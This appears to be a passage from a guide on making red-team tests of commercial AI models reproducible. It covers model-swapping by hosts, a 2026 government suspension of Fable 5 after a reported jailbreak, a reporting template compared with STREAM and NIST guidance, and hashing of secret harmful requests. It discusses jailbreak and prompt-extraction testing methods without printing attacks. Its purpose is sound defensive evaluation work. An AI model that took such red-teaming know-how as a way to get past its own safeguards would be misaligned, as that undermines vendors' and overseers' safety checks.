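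Model equality testing detected quantized versions of larger models, but failed when the host sent only a fifth of requests to the altered version. A newer method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's endpoint with a "fingerprint" taken from a trusted one. The researchers tried it on 16 models from ten families, including Claude and GPT models, and used it to estimate what share of requests a reseller had diverted.

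The strongest remedy for hosts swapping models is hardware that runs the model in a protected area of the chip and lets customers verify which model is running. In Cai and colleagues' trial, this reduced the server's total output by less than 3% when it was handling 64 requests at once. That slowdown seems acceptable, but hosts have to choose to offer the hardware, and a host that swaps models has no reason to.

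In the same study, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8%. Quantization may not matter much for a red-team score either, but the benchmarks covered knowledge, science and mathematics, so they don't show whether it changes what a model refuses. A tester can avoid the question by downloading the weights and running the model without a host, or can at least name the host. The charity buys directly from its four vendors, so it doesn't risk a dishonest reseller, but it has no trusted copy to compare against.

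### When a model disappears

Vendors usually announce model retirements in advance, but a model can also become unavailable in an evening. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer.

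Willison had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute that night. It got its last reply shortly before 9:58 p.m. A minute later it got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored access worldwide, according to Fortune (2026).

The shutdown must have stopped any API test of Fable 5 that was under way, though the number of studies it interrupted is unknown. A script that followed the advice in the error message would have damaged the results more than one that crashed, because it would have recorded replies from Opus 4.8 in the rest of the Fable 5 column.

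A researcher also could not safely resume the test in July where it had stopped, because Fable's safeguards may have changed. The US commerce secretary said that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests. The cautious choice would be to start again and report the June replies separately.

Anthropic understood that a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted the order, and it considered the jailbreak narrow and minor. A red-team finding can therefore help cause the withdrawal of the model that other teams would need to check the finding.

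Running the tests in random order offers some protection if a vendor's model becomes unavailable halfway through. If the charity's script mixes vendors, requests and conditions, the replies already collected for that model are a random sample of the planned ones. The charity would then have a less precise result for the whole test suite, rather than a result for only half of it.

### A reporting template

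The charity can fill in the template below once for each vendor. The last column shows whether the same information is in the summary checklist of STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Item | What to record | In STREAM's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The name the script requested and the name each reply returned | Yes |
| Dates | Start and end of every run, with the time zone | No |
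| Endpoint | API, app or cloud service; live or batch; type of account | No |
| Region | Where the account is registered, and the server region if the customer can choose it | No |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, reply limit and tools, including defaults | Partly |
| System prompt | Full text, or "none" | Partly |
| Safeguards | Filters on or off; how often a substitute model replied | Yes |
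| Requests | Number, source and categories; full text or hashes | Number, format and one example |
| Attack and attempts | Family of attack, replies per request, and calls used for tuning | Partly |
| Exclusions | Each request, reply or model left out, and why | No |
| Judge | Model, version and instructions; share of harmful replies caught; false-alarm rate; agreement between human raters | Mostly |
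| Results | Counts for each request, and totals with their uncertainty | Totals and uncertainty |
| Raw outputs | Where they are, who can see them and for how long | One example |
| Code | Exact version of the scripts and test software | No |
| Cost | Tokens, cached tokens, prices on the day, and hours of human work | No |

Several of these are easy to get wrong. The model name returned can differ from the one requested if the vendor reroutes the request, so the script should save both. The charity should record the temperature as a number rather than as "default", because the vendor may later change the default. The type of account may also matter, as SpaceXAI told GAO.

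To reproduce a test of agents, another team also needs a record of the test environment and its network rules. SC Media's columnist suggests giving each run an identifier for its stored evidence.

### How STREAM and the official guidance compare

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, then set out 28 reporting criteria in six groups in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote the standard mainly for AI companies reporting their own benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. A reader can give a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one it partly satisfies. The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to another paper doesn't count.

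STREAM measures only how well a report describes a test. A report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it describes the test candidly. McCaslin and colleagues also say that meeting the criteria isn't sufficient for red-teaming, which explains some of the gaps in the table. A company that tests its own model before release has little need to record which region or type of account it used, but an outsider's result may depend on both.

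The charity should still borrow two of STREAM's requirements. The first is to state which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators decided this in advance. In one of the standard's model answers, the evaluators had registered beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacked a certain laboratory skill. The charity could similarly write down, before testing, how large a gap it would need to call one vendor worse than another. The second is to report any notable disagreements over what the results mean, which would be useful in a study with several raters and four vendors who may object to the findings.

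In January 2026, the American standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and names third-party evaluators among its main readers. The guidance came from CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

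AI 800-2 covers the whole process, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results, whereas STREAM covers only the report. AI 800-2 is also closer to what a reproducing team needs. According to Princeton's comment, the draft advises evaluators to document their settings, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They use five runs per task, as does the charity.

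NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, built on the draft in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, the provider and the exact code version. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes it harder to pass off a lucky pilot as the result. To catch a badly configured host, evaluators should compare a small sample of their results with published scores before starting the full run.

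The network's guide excludes red-teaming, and some of its advice needs adapting. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and the rest for the reported result. That would leave the charity about 100 of its 400 requests for the test, and a 5% failure rate would have an uncertainty of ±4.3 percentage points. The guide acknowledges that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. The charity would do better to write 20 or 30 extra requests to develop its template and keep all 400 for the test.

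None of the three documents contains a complete form for red-teamers. The biggest omission is the attack budget, meaning the number of attempts and tuning calls. Without that information, another team can follow every other instruction and still get a very different success rate.

### Reproducing a test when the prompts are secret

The charity plans to withhold its story template and most of its harmful requests, which another team needs to reproduce the result. Sharing these files with vetted researchers solves most of the problem. If the charity tested a model on AWS, it would also need AWS's written agreement to this arrangement, because AWS's terms require testers to publish everything needed to repeat the test. Three other measures help readers who will never see the files.

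A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the charity publishes the hash of its request file before testing, it can later prove to a vetted researcher that it didn't swap out inconvenient requests. Publishing the hash doesn't warn the vendors about the plan, because nobody can work out the file's contents from it.

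Hashes of individual requests are less secure, because an outsider can guess. Anyone could take the public prompt sets, calculate the hash of every entry and look for matches. The charity can prevent this by adding a different long random string to each request:

published hash = hash(random string + request)

If a vendor disputes request 212, the charity can show an arbiter that request and its random string without revealing the other 399. A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed, not that the requests were fair or that the charity sent them.

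The charity can publish harmless stand-ins for the restricted requests, in the same file format, with the code and the judge's instructions. For example, a system prompt might forbid the model from revealing the ingredients of an imaginary soup, and the requests would try to get them. The charity runs the stand-ins on all four products during the main test and publishes the scores. Another team can then check that its own copy of the software gives similar scores before it applies for the restricted files.

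Harmless stand-ins can show whether the test setup works, but they can't confirm the original finding. A model may protect a secret soup recipe much less carefully than it refuses to help with forgery, and the vendor's filters won't react to a request for the recipe. The two failure rates could therefore differ widely even if both are correct.

The most convincing evidence for readers is that an independent team with access to everything reran the test before publication and got the same answer. STREAM similarly allows a developer to leave dangerous details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and prints that body's statement.

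A university group could try to reproduce the charity's result by sending all 400 requests in the template to each vendor once. That is 1,600 calls, or about $100 at the earlier prices with reasoning included. For a vendor with a 20% failure rate, the two teams' results should agree to within about 3 percentage points. The group should use its own accounts, write its own script and have its own raters check a sample of replies, because any bugs in the charity's software would otherwise affect both results. The group's accounts also need the vendors' permission, so the charity should name the group in its original letters.

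The group should finish its rerun before the charity reports its findings to the vendors, ideally within days of the main test. Once the vendors know the findings, they may change their filters, and a later rerun would test different products. An urgent warning to a vendor shouldn't wait for the rerun, even though the rerun may then fail.

The group's statement should list the files it saw, the dates of its calls, the failure rates it measured and any disagreement with the charity. A statement that said only "We reviewed the methodology" would give readers almost no information. The charity should also commit, before it knows what the group will find, to publishing the statement. Otherwise it could keep trying teams until one agreed with it.

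A trusted organisation could also hold the prompts permanently and run them on request. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that works roughly this way for ordinary benchmarks. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that outside experts can submit a dataset and receive scores for leading models, while NIST keeps the data out of training. The first tasks involve models that interpret images, in fields such as genomics and public safety.

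Scale AI, a company that makes benchmarks, likewise keeps the data for its 600-question chemistry test private. It developed the test with the renamed CAISI to study questions that could have both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop reports that Scale AI has run the test on about 30 frontier models.

A similar service for red-team suites would let a newspaper check whether next year's products still fail the charity's test without receiving the template. The host would need the vendors' continuing permission to attack their products. It would also have to keep adding new requests, because vendors could recognise the old ones in their logs after the first run.
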